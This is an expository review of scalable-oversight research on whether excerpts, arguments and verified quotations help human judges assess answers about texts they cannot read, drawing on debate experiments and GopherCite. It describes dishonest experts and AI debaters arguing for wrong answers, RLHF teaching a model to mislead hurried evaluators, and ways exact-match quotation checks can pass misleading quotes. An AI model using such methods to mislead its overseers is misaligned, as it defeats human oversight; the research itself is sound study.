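# Whether Evidence Helps Human Judges Assess Answers They Cannot Verify

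## The problem: judging answers to a text one has not read

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. In the strand of this research that concerns evidence, a person (the judge) has to decide which answer to a question is correct but cannot read the text that would settle it (the source). The expert who has read the source, human or AI, may not be honest. The judge gets a few snippets, which are short verbatim excerpts of the source that somebody else has chosen. Since 2022, researchers at New York University and the AI company Anthropic have put paid participants in roughly this position to find out how much more often people are right with help than without it.

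*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with an example. The paper's source texts are mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In this one, a space pilot named Si Pond retires, accepts a gold watch at a banquet and celebrates at a hotel bar, the Kudos Room. The question is what showed Si's humility. One candidate answer is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room; the other is his quaint behaviour at the banquet. Three snippets accompany each answer. In the Kudos Room snippets, Si recalls dreaming of such places in his cockpit, gives a flustered reply when a woman notices his space pin, and finds her as dazzling as she finds him. In the banquet snippets, he does not share the officials' standards of comfort, prefers a small income to more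 flights, and would have liked something more tangible than a watch.

A judge with only these lines to go on could defend either answer. The Kudos Room is the correct one. In the story itself, Reynolds's *Spaceman on a Spree* (1963), Si makes his halting speech at the banquet while "grinning inwardly", because the officials want him to keep flying and no longer have any hold on him. That passage comes a few paragraphs after the banquet snippets and does real damage to the banquet answer, but nobody quoted it. Nor did anybody quote the passage where Si pins on his badge for the prestige and, on his way to the hotel, announces that nothing is too good for him, which a judge might well hold against the correct answer. (In the experiment the judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds, hardly long enough to find either passage by luck.)

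### Why approval is a weak training signal

Definitions of scalable oversight have shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two of them. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as making good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The Si Pond case is closer to the first definition, which concerns scarce human time, than to the second, which concerns ability, since nobody doubts that the judge could read the story. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) combines the two concerns by saying that developers need accurate training supervision for models whose outputs people can no longer check efficiently.

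The problem becomes pressing when developers use human judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping language models, people score or rank a model's outputs. Developers fit a second model to predict those scores, then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted scores. This process rewards truth only to the extent that the people scoring can recognize it. If they can't, a false answer that reads well can score as high as a true one, and the process trains models merely to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that such training made a model better at convincing evaluators who were short of time, but no better at the task.

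Snippets are one of several proposed solutions. Most of the others add more AI to the process, for instance by having two systems argue against each other or having one criticise another's work. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

### What stops a judge from verifying

A judge may have no access to the source. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study never saw the story and knew only what the experts told them about it and quoted from it. Outside the laboratory, the source might be a confidential file or a body of research too large for anyone to hand over.

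A judge who has the text open on the screen but lacks the time to read it properly is in much the same position as one who cannot see it. Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, explains that in his group's experiments reading time stands in for expertise. Reading one of the stories properly takes about 20 minutes, and the group wants to get reliable answers from people who don't spend that long.

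A judge may also lack skill rather than access to the material. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave an AI system to write it. These users can open every file but cannot tell from the files whether the program does what they meant.

A judge who lacks access to a text, or time to read it, has an access gap if they would understand the missing information on seeing it. A judge who could read everything and still misinterpret it has a skill gap. A well-chosen excerpt is an obvious remedy for an access gap because it supplies some of the missing information, but it is much less obvious that an excerpt from a medical paper helps someone who cannot understand medical papers. Parrish and colleagues mention that help might be useful with both dense technical texts and texts that are merely long,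 and they chose to study the long ones. Michael and colleagues list as a limitation that their experts' only advantage was having the text. Most of the human evidence on snippets therefore concerns access gaps, and applying it to skill gaps requires further argument.

### Sandwiching

To test any of these remedies, an experimenter has to know the right answer while the judge does not. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to do this called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task at which an AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looks for a method that lets the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. Her examples include non-programmers supervising a model that writes code, people who know very little economics or physics supervising a model that answers questions in those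 fields, and people who speak only one language supervising a model that translates.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure. Non-experts work with the model, using whatever method is under test, until they are satisfied that they can rely on the results. Experts mark the work only after that. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts should stay out of the training process and contribute no data to it, because the experiment stands in for a future with no human experts to ask. A method that depended on expert knowledge would fail in that future, when people needed it.

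The same commenter doubted that the problem would be easy to solve, giving the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner understands the business and the lawyer understands the law, but centuries of practice have not produced a dependable way for them to do as well together as an owner who also knows the law. This is a fair warning about gaps in skill, but it applies less when the non-expert lacks only a text. Another reader of Cotra's post noted that researchers can create such non-experts by giving capable people too little time or withholding relevant facts.

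The story experiments do this. They also don't need live experts, because they use a multiple-choice test with a reliable answer key. The experts are in effect the people who earlier read the stories at leisure and agreed on the answers.

### The QuALITY reading test

That answer key comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a test of how well AI models understand long documents. It has 6,737 questions, each with four options, on 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books; the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, and paid them a bonus for questions that careful readers could answer but hurried readers could not.

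Two groups of readers then answered every question. In the first group, five people each read the question and options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. In the second group, three or five other people read the whole text with no time limit. The official answer was the one chosen by a majority of the question's writer and the untimed readers. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous. The hard subset, 49.9% of the total, consists of the questions that most of the timed readers got wrong.

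The hurried readers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. To measure how well people do with the full text, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions and took the majority answer. That answer was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% on the hard subset. A single reader would probably score a little lower than a panel of three, so comparing one judge with these figures is slightly unfair to the judge.

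The hard questions are especially difficult to answer from snippets. Readers rated 81.3% of them as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context, and about a quarter as needing a third of the text or more. Pang and colleagues also tested AI models on excerpts found by using the correct answer as the search query. The best model scored only 78.3%, compared with 55.4% when the search did not use the answer. They concluded that extracting the relevant passages is not enough and that the questions require reasoning over the whole text. That inference is weak for human judges, because the models of 2021 were poor at understanding any text, which may explain the shortfall. The AI system in *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) scored about 87%. QuALITY is now much less useful as a test of AI, but it still works for studying human judges who have not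 read the text.

Fiction suits this purpose because nobody can work out from general knowledge what a character such as Si Pond did at a banquet. Some judges could answer a question about economics or medicine from memory, and the experimenter could not tell how much they had learned from the snippets. Michael and colleagues checked for prior knowledge by giving judges two answers per question and asking for a probability on each before showing any evidence. In 91% of debates, the judge started between 45% and 55%. This check matters more when the judge is an AI model, because the stories are freely available online and probably in the training data of large models, so an AI judge might have memorized their plots.

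### Measuring what the evidence adds

Three quantities recur in what follows. Floor accuracy is how often the judge is right with no help and no source. Full-source accuracy is how often people are right when they can read the whole source without a time limit. The accuracy gain is accuracy with the evidence minus accuracy in the same task without it. Since a gain of ten points means more when only fifteen were available than when fifty were, it is useful to put it in proportion:

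share of the gap closed = (accuracy with evidence − floor accuracy) ÷ (full-source accuracy − floor accuracy)

In an invented example, judges choosing between two answers are right 50% of the time unaided, people who read the whole source are right 90% of the time, and judges who see only snippets are right 74% of the time. The snippets add 24 points out of a possible 40, so they close 60% of the gap. If the snippets had instead lowered the judges' accuracy to 45%, the share of the gap closed would be negative.

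The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the same judges could have reached 66% by skimming the source for a minute. Measured from there, the snippets add 8 points out of a possible 24 and close a third of the gap, though accuracy with the snippets is still 74%. Either baseline, judging with nothing or after a minute's skim, may be the right one, depending on what the judge would do without the snippets. Bowman and colleagues' results, from people with five minutes per question and an AI assistant, show the same effect in real data. The help closes 63% of the gap to full-source accuracy when measured from the score of the people working alone, and 37% when measured from the best score of the AI working alone.

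The top of the scale must also be set carefully. Setting it at 100% in the invented case would cut the share of the gap closed from 60% to 48%, and 100% is too high for most real tests because some questions are arguable and some official answers are wrong. Michael and colleagues estimated their ceiling by asking the debaters, who had read the stories, to rate the official answers afterwards. The debaters found about 10% of the questions completely arguable and about 3% of the answers mistaken. Counting an arguable question as half right gives a ceiling of about 92.5%.

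For two conditions to count as "the same task", the judges must also have had similar practice and the questions must have the same number of options. The accuracy of Pang and colleagues' hurried readers rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching. An experimenter who compared unaided beginners with practised judges who had snippets could therefore report a 19-point gain that the snippets did not cause. Guessing yields 25% on the original four-option questions and 50% once the experimenter cuts them to two options, so raw accuracies from the two formats cannot be compared directly.

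### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. It shows whether judges know when they are likely to be wrong, which accuracy alone does not. A well-calibrated judge is right on 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers sort verdicts into bands by stated confidence, take the difference between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the differences. If a judge claims 90% confidence in one band and is right 70% of the time, that band has an error of 20 points.

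Stated confidence is only worth measuring if judges report it honestly, and Michael and colleagues scored their judges so that honest reports had the highest expected score. Apart from a small penalty for each extra round of questioning, a judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A judge who gives an answer 50% scores −1 whichever answer is correct. One who gives it 90% scores −0.15 if it is correct and −3.3 if it is wrong. A judge who is 70% sure can expect about −0.88 by reporting 70% and about −1.35 by reporting 95%.

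Of two equally accurate judges, the better calibrated one is safer to rely on, because low confidence marks the verdicts that need another look or more evidence. If snippets raised confidence more than accuracy, judges would make fewer mistakes but be surer of the ones they still made. Good calibration alone does not make a judge useful, since someone who answers two-option questions by tossing a coin and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

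## Do selected excerpts raise accuracy, and do arguments add anything?

The Si Pond question is one of nearly 1,500 that Parrish and colleagues put to human judges in their single-turn experiment, in which each side made its case only once. The experiment is still the most direct test of how snippets affect a person's accuracy, and it also tested whether adding arguments, free-form prose written to persuade the judges, helps further. Snippets raised accuracy by several points, and adding arguments did not raise it further.

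### The single-turn experiment

The group hired 14 experienced freelance writers through Upwork to read the QuALITY stories in full. Each question now had two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Writers were each assigned an option, for which they wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. Nobody told them which option was correct, though a careful reader of the story would usually know. When a judge chose the option a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, which gave writers an incentive to make wrong answers convincing.

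A wrong option counted as tempting if at least three of the five hurried readers in the original QuALITY study chose it, or if more than half of the readers who took their time named it as the best wrong answer. About half of the questions had a wrong option that met both conditions.

The 194 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock, which opened the story. In one condition judges saw only the story, in another they also saw the snippets for both answers, and in a third they saw the story, snippets and arguments. When the time ran out, everything disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer. Correct answers earned a bonus, and judges learned immediately whether they were right. Three people judged each question in each condition. Judges improved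 by about four points with practice, but this can't explain the differences between conditions because judges alternated between them.

Parrish and colleagues break down accuracy by the rule that the wrong option met:

| Rule met by the wrong option | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments | Gain from snippets | Change when arguments are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | +5.3 | −1.6 |
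| Tempted hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | +3.8 | −2.8 |
| Tempted careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | +9.8 | −4.6 |

Snippets raised accuracy in every row, by 4 to 10 points. With three judges on each of about 700 questions, the sampling error on a difference in the top row is roughly 1.5 points. The snippet gain there is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but the 1.6-point drop with arguments could easily be. Accuracy also dropped with arguments in the other two rows, so they may have done slight harm, but the safer reading is that they added nothing.

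The gain from snippets depended mostly on how badly judges did without them. Accuracy with snippets was nearly the same in all three rows, while accuracy with the story alone varied by almost eight points. Parrish and colleagues had no convincing explanation for that variation. They would have expected judges with only the story to struggle most with the options that had tempted hurried readers, because the two groups had such similar tasks, but the opposite happened.

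The improvement is modest compared with what people can do with the whole text. If we take Pang and colleagues' 93.5% as full-source accuracy, the snippets closed about a fifth of the gap to it in the top row and about a third in the bottom row. That figure comes from four-option questions, so the true ceiling here may be slightly higher. The median judge also answered faster with the snippets, in 54 seconds rather than 69.

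### Snippets as evidence and as pointers

Clicking on a snippet scrolled the story to where it appeared and highlighted it. Snippets were therefore both evidence and pointers to parts of the story worth reading in the remaining seconds.

The Si Pond question shows how much it might matter that a snippet directs the judge to a place in the text. A judge who clicked on one of the banquet snippets and read on for twenty seconds could have found the unquoted lines about Si's speech, which count against the banquet answer, even though the snippet was chosen to support that wrong answer.

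Judges who cannot open the source get no such help, so the gain of 4 to 10 points may overstate how much snippets would help them. It may also be an underestimate, because the comparison group had 90 seconds with the story and would have found some of the useful passages unaided. A judge who starts with nothing has more to gain from the same snippets. Separating these effects would have required a condition with snippets and no story.

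Among the 91 judges who completed the follow-up survey, those who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate, both with and without arguments on the screen. This doesn't settle whether the snippets helped, because conscientious people are probably more likely both to read snippets and to be right for other reasons.

Judges also favored options with more snippets. Each additional snippet raised the share of judges choosing an option by 2.8 points when there were no arguments and by 4.2 points when there were. These estimates pool correct and incorrect options. Longer arguments also raised the share, by about 1.2 points for every ten extra words, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for incorrect ones. An expert defending a false answer could therefore win votes just by quoting more, as long as the story had suitable passages to quote.

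### Excerpts with no source to open

An earlier experiment avoids the pointer problem because its readers never saw the source and had no arguments to read either. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, used software to choose the excerpts. They first trained an AI model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. They then assigned each answer option to a separate program, whose task was to find the sentences in the passage that would most convince the model of that option. The basic method adds one sentence at a time:

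next sentence = the sentence *s* that maximises p(assigned option | sentences chosen so far plus *s*, the question, all the options)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the assigned option, given only the chosen sentences. Some programs tested every sentence on the model, some were trained to predict its output, and some used simple measures of word similarity.

Sentences that convince a model can also help people answer questions. Perez and colleagues took 100 questions each from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for Chinese students, and had five people answer each question. Accuracy was 52.5% on RACE and 43.3% on DREAM with no passage, and 82.3% and 93.0% with the whole passage. When people saw only one sentence chosen in favour of each option, their accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 73.2% on RACE and from 70.0% to 83.8% on DREAM, depending on which program chose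 the sentences. The excerpts closed between 44% and 69% of the gap between no passage and the whole passage on RACE, and between 54% and 81% on DREAM.

These shares are far larger than the fifth or so in the story experiment, but the difference can be explained by how much of the text each group saw. The exam passages averaged 18 sentences in RACE and 12 in DREAM, and the excerpts made up about a fifth of them. The snippets for a QuALITY question averaged at most about 200 words, or 4% of a 5,000-word story, and most of the hard QuALITY questions need more context than that. The exam readers also had seen none of the passage before they read the excerpts, whereas the story judges had already skimmed the story. Still, the result shows that excerpts alone can work as evidence, even when readers cannot consult the source.

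The excerpts seem to have helped because they were relevant, and competition between the programs was only one way to find relevant sentences. Sentences picked only for their similarity to the question, without regard to any answer option, gave 69.7% accuracy on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM, about as good as the typical set of sentences picked by the competing programs.

Perez and colleagues also showed readers one sentence supporting one option and nothing for the others. With the program that worked best on RACE, a sentence supporting the correct option raised the share of readers choosing it from 52.5% to 74.6%. A sentence supporting a wrong option raised that option's share from 15.8% to 31.1%. A genuine quotation can therefore roughly double the share of readers who choose a wrong option, though correct options remained much easier to support.

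The accuracy of a judge who sees both sides depends on how much easier it is to find support for correct answers than for wrong ones. Among the programs tested on DREAM, one was better than another at finding support for correct answers (82.5% of readers chose them, against 79.4%) and worse at finding support for wrong ones (34.6% against 38.7%). When the sentences for all options appeared together, readers were right 83.8% of the time with the first program's choices and 75.0% with the second's. Anything that makes wrong answers easier to defend, relative to correct ones, should lower the judge's accuracy.

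### A second round of argument

The arguments in the single-turn experiment may have failed because the writers argued for different options independently, so nobody rebutted the misleading arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility by hiring professional writers to rebut the existing arguments, with further snippets where useful.

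They also chose their judges more carefully and gave them more time. They recruited 32 people, many with backgrounds in fields such as teaching, writing or law, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. In the main experiment, judges had up to five minutes per judgment, with the story available. They gave one verdict after the opening round and another after the counter-arguments. As before, some judgments came with arguments and snippets, and others with snippets alone.

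Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. The initial payment scheme favoured abstaining unless a judge was at least 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues found that judges were overconfident, partly because some disliked appearing indecisive, so they changed the payments to favour abstaining below 75% confidence.

The arguments again brought no benefit. Under the 60% scheme, judges who had only snippets gave 74.8% correct and 17.1% incorrect verdicts in the opening round and abstained on the rest. With arguments, the figures were 72.8% and 20.4%. Counter-arguments did not help either, and the figures after them were 72.2% and 20.7%. Excluding abstentions, judges were correct about 81% of the time with snippets alone and 78% with arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under the 75% scheme, 82 to 83% of the verdicts they gave were correct,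 with or without arguments. A judge who declines to answer when unsure may be harder to mislead, but the experiment is too small to establish that.

Poorly written arguments are an unlikely explanation. Members of the research team reread a sample of the stories and rated the arguments from 1 to 10, and every category averaged above 7. About 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers directly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut.

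The two-turn study did not test whether snippets help, because every judge had them. Parrish and colleagues left out a no-snippet condition, reasoning that their earlier study had already shown the benefit. Their pilot included judgments made before the story became available, but they used the pilot to select judges and set time limits. The evidence that snippets help people with these stories therefore still comes from the single-turn experiment, which used clickable pointers.

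### Quotations without arguments

Neither of these studies tested arguments without snippets. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together, but with an AI model as the judge. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, had to answer hard QuALITY questions without access to the story. The experts were copies of the same model that could read the story. In some runs two experts argued for opposite answers (debate), and in others a single expert argued for one answer (consultancy). Software marked for the judge which quotations matched the story word for word.

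In both debate and consultancy, the AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues conclude that an expert defending a wrong answer can lie more easily in free prose, and that adding any prose to the quotations makes that expert more persuasive. They still used both in the rest of their work because the combination reads more naturally and is closer to how people use language models.

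This agrees with the human results, and it removes the pointer problem, since the judge had no story to open. Memorized plots probably don't explain the result either, because AI judges that saw only the question and options scored about 48%, no better than guessing. But prose may hurt an AI judge more than a person. The experts produced 16 versions of each contribution and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. AI judges in the same study also favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, and sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. Human judges in the single-turn experiment also favoured longer arguments, but only slightly.

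The paper's main finding is that human judges reached 88% accuracy after watching debates, which gave them both quotations and arguments. Some of that accuracy may have come from the quotations alone, but no human judges were tested with only quotations, so the human data cannot show how much.

More recent human studies nearly fill this gap. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people an AI's answers to hard two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three web links, or with both. Averaging the results for right and wrong AI answers, people were correct 44.5% of the time with the bare answer, 47.7% with the explanation, 52.6% with the links and 51.5% with both.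 As with the stories, evidence helped more than prose, and adding prose to evidence gave no further benefit. However, the links only pointed to evidence, and people clicked on one in only about a quarter of cases.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. People who saw only three paragraphs, which a search program had matched to the AI's answer, judged 83.1% of the details correctly. Those with the whole article judged 85.7% correctly, and those with only an AI's written justification 80.8%. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Since the group with paragraphs could not open the article, its result supports the idea that excerpts can be nearly as useful as the whole of a short source. But no group judged without help, and none had both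 the paragraphs and a justification, so the study could not measure how much excerpts raise accuracy or whether adding a justification to them helps.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the only help was written arguments. Some of the 192 participants read an AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it, while the others questioned it without reading any. The arguments made no difference to overall accuracy, but they helped on questions where the AI's own answer was wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found no significant benefit in fact-checking from adding an AI's explanation to Wikipedia passages.

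No human study since 2022 seems to have tested every combination of rival experts' excerpts and arguments on judges who could not see the source. The claim that such people would do best with excerpts alone is an inference from results for judges who could open the story and for non-human judges.

### Why prose can cancel the benefit

Lack of time is one possible explanation. Two 500-character arguments come to about 170 words, which take about 40 seconds to read. Yet the median judge in the single-turn experiment took only three seconds longer with arguments than without. Judges must have skipped either the arguments or the snippets and story they would otherwise have read. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* offers some support for the idea that prose competes with evidence for attention.

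In that 2026 study, people checking factual claims relied on the evidence more than on anything else when no real explanation came with it. When an explanation of the AI's uncertainty came with it, they reported using the two equally often. Time pressure can't be the only reason, though, because arguments were no more useful to judges who had five minutes.

Mistrust also played a part. Of the 91 judges who completed the single-turn survey, 51 said they used the arguments, 21 said they ignored them, in some cases after finding that the arguments had misled them, and 19 gave unclear answers. The judges who used the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them, so the arguments seem to have been of little use even to the judges who used them.

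The more basic problem is that an argument can include things that the source does not contain. Snippets have to come from the story, which usually has less to support a wrong answer, but someone arguing for that answer can add claims of their own. In the Si Pond case, for example, the banquet argument asserts that Si doesn't care for symbols of prestige. The snippet behind this claim shows only that he was not keen on the watch, and the passage about his badge contradicts the claim. A judge who saw only the snippet might well have wondered what it had to do with humility, a connection that the argument supplies.

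Prose can do the same for a correct answer by explaining context that won't fit into 250 characters. It helps the judge overall only if it helps the correct side more, and in these experiments it seems to have helped the wrong side at least as much.

In one example from the two-turn study, a writer's own prose made up for missing evidence. In the story, an alien ship has trapped a group of people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same lines, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters will be displeased. Those lines fit either answer. The writer defending the wrong one added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, which sounds reasonable but has no basis in the quotation.

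The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This point is decisive, but no snippet can prove it, because a snippet shows only part of the story. The judges in this experiment could have searched the story for the word "bounty", but a judge without the story would have had to decide which writer to believe.

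## What a verified quotation proves and what it leaves open

Both writers in the debate about the alien ship quoted real lines, but a dishonest writer could have made up a line in which the ship mentions bounty hunters. A judge who couldn't open the story would have had no way to catch it. Experiments that keep the source from the judge therefore use software to confirm that each quotation appears in the source word for word. This stops experts from using invented quotations, but the judge still has to work out what the real ones show.

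### How the check works

AI experts in Khan and colleagues' debates had to put markers around any words they quoted from the story. Software then converted the quotation and the story to lower case, removed the punctuation and looked for an exact match. It labelled the quotation verified if it found a match and unverified if it didn't. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The software didn't check or label words that an expert put in ordinary quotation marks without the markers.

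Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used the same check with AI judges and told them to distrust both quotations labelled unverified and words in ordinary quotation marks. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, which used human experts, judges also had a side panel that listed the quotations in the order they appear in the story. Order can matter a good deal, since a promise made before a betrayal means something different from one made after it.

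Without the check, the expert defending the banquet answer in the Si Pond case could invent a scene in which Si blushes and hands back the gold watch. The opposing expert could deny that the scene exists and quote the real one, but the judge would have no way to tell which one Reynolds wrote. With only one expert, nobody would object. Khan and colleagues found that their weaker AI debaters sometimes produced quotations of more than seven words that resembled nothing in the story. The check makes both sides quote from the same text, and 81% of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

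An exact-match check can fail an honest quotation and still pass a misleading one. An honest expert who gets one word wrong, or joins two passages with an ellipsis, gets the same label as one who made up the whole quotation. Yet the words "Si was humble" would pass if the story contained "Nobody thought Si was humble". Because the software ignores punctuation, a question could also pass as a statement, or a character's lie as the narrator's own words.

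The label also has to influence the judge. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges by altering the labels in debates on 150 questions, so that one side's genuine quotations appeared as unverified or lost their markers. Under the first set of instructions, this made no difference to accuracy, which means the judges believed unverified quotations just as much as verified ones. With more explicit instructions, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations had lost their verified status and low when the right side's had.

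The quotations labeled as tampered were all real, so a judge who followed the labels was sometimes led away from the right answer. The check's small errors do more harm when a judge takes it seriously.

### Four questions about one quotation

Suppose an expert claims that a supplement helps people sleep and, as evidence, quotes a magazine report of a trial: "People who took the supplement slept 40 minutes longer than people who took a dummy pill." This example shows four ways a quotation can fail to help a judge. Each row of the table covers a case where the questions in the rows above it have satisfactory answers.

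| Question | How the quotation could fail | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do the words appear in the source? | The magazine printed 14 minutes, and the expert changed it to 40. | A search of the article for the exact words |
| Do the words support the claim? | The magazine did print 40, but the expert uses the sentence to claim that the supplement cures insomnia. | A careful comparison of the sentence with the claim |
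| Is the source itself right? | The expert claims only that the supplement helps people sleep, but the magazine misreported the trial, which found no difference. | The trial's own results |
| Does anything omitted overturn the words? | The magazine reported the trial correctly, but its next paragraph adds that the people who took the supplement had also given up coffee. | The rest of the article |

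Software can check only whether the quoted words appear in the source. The judge decides whether they support the claim, and needs only the quotation and the claim to do so, provided the judge understands both. Almost anyone can see that a sentence about sleeping longer is not about curing insomnia, but a judge who lacks the relevant skills might not know what a table of regression coefficients supports.

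However carefully a judge reads a quotation, they need information from outside it to learn that the source is mistaken or that the next paragraph undermines the argument. That information may be in a different document. For example, a study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it.

In the story experiments, the source cannot be wrong in this way, because the story determines what Si Pond did. The human results with QuALITY therefore come from a setting that is safer in one respect than medicine or news, where an honest expert can mislead a judge by accurately quoting a bad source. Experts can still mislead judges about a story by leaving out evidence. In Michael and colleagues' single-expert sessions, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved key evidence that they could not get from a dishonest expert.

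### GopherCite

The QuALITY experiments used quotations to help judges choose between two given answers. Other researchers trained AI systems to supply quotations with their answers to ordinary questions, so that readers could check the answers. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, one of the first large attempts at this. The AI company DeepMind built it on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

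GopherCite forwards the user's question to Google Search and retrieves several web pages. The model reads them in turn and writes up to 64 candidate responses, each with an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. A second, smaller model then scores the candidates on how likely people are to prefer them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

Once the model begins a quotation, software restricts it to words that exactly reproduce a passage of the retrieved page, so it cannot invent a quotation. Without this restriction, the model produced perfect quotations only about 75% of the time after an initial round of training.

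For the training, paid raters saw a question and two responses, and judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in conversation. It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer did not count as supported if the rater needed further information or happened to know it was false. Raters then chose the response they preferred, and the scoring model learned to predict their choices from about 33,000 comparisons.

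An answer can meet only one of the two criteria, plausibility and support. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 and quoted lines of the poem that contain no date. Raters found this answer plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that does. Raters marked this answer as supported but implausible, because the quotation backed the claim but the claim didn't answer the question.

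Menick and colleagues tested the system on factual questions that people had typed into Google and on requests for explanations from a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five. Raters judged the best version's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of the 115 factual questions and 67% of the 121 requests for explanations. They judged the same of 83.5% of the factual answers and supporting paragraphs that human annotators had chosen from Wikipedia. The gap between the system and the annotators is four answers out of 115, which could easily be chance.

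Much of this performance came from choosing among candidate answers. Raters approved of 50% of the same model's first answers to the factual questions, and 80% when the scoring model picked the best of 64 answers to each question.

GopherCite also used the scoring model to decide when to decline, replying "I don't know" if even the best candidate scored below a threshold. When it answered only the 70% of questions on which its scores were highest, the share of plausible and supported answers rose above 90% for factual questions and above 80% for explanations. This helps a judge decide which answers need a closer look. But the scores predict what raters will approve of, so declining removes answers that look badly supported and protects much less against a false answer with a convincing quotation.

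### Supported answers that are false

This procedure did not test whether the source was right or whether the rest of the page undermined the quotation. The raters judged by the quotation and the page's title. Menick and colleagues also withheld the full page from the scoring model, so that it would have the same information as a human user. A score of 80% therefore means that people usually found the quotation convincing, which does not guarantee that the answer was right. In *GopherCite*, the company's announcement of the system, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) blur this distinction by telling general readers that the system answers factual questions "correctly" about 80% of the time.

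To measure the difference, Menick and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions and fictions. Raters first assessed the answers and quotations in the usual way and found 59.3% of them plausible and supported. In a separate assessment, raters saw the same answers without the quotations, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers. They found 22.4% of the answers truthful, and 22.2% both truthful and informative.

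At least 36.9% of the answers (59.3 minus 22.4) were therefore plausible and supported but not truthful. The original Gopher, which gave no quotations, was truthful more often, at 31.0%. But it also gave fewer informative answers, and a noncommittal answer can count as truthful on this test. The test uses trick questions, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary use, but they show how often supported answers can be untruthful.

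When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer plausible and supported, but untrue. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, the system answered "burn them", with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

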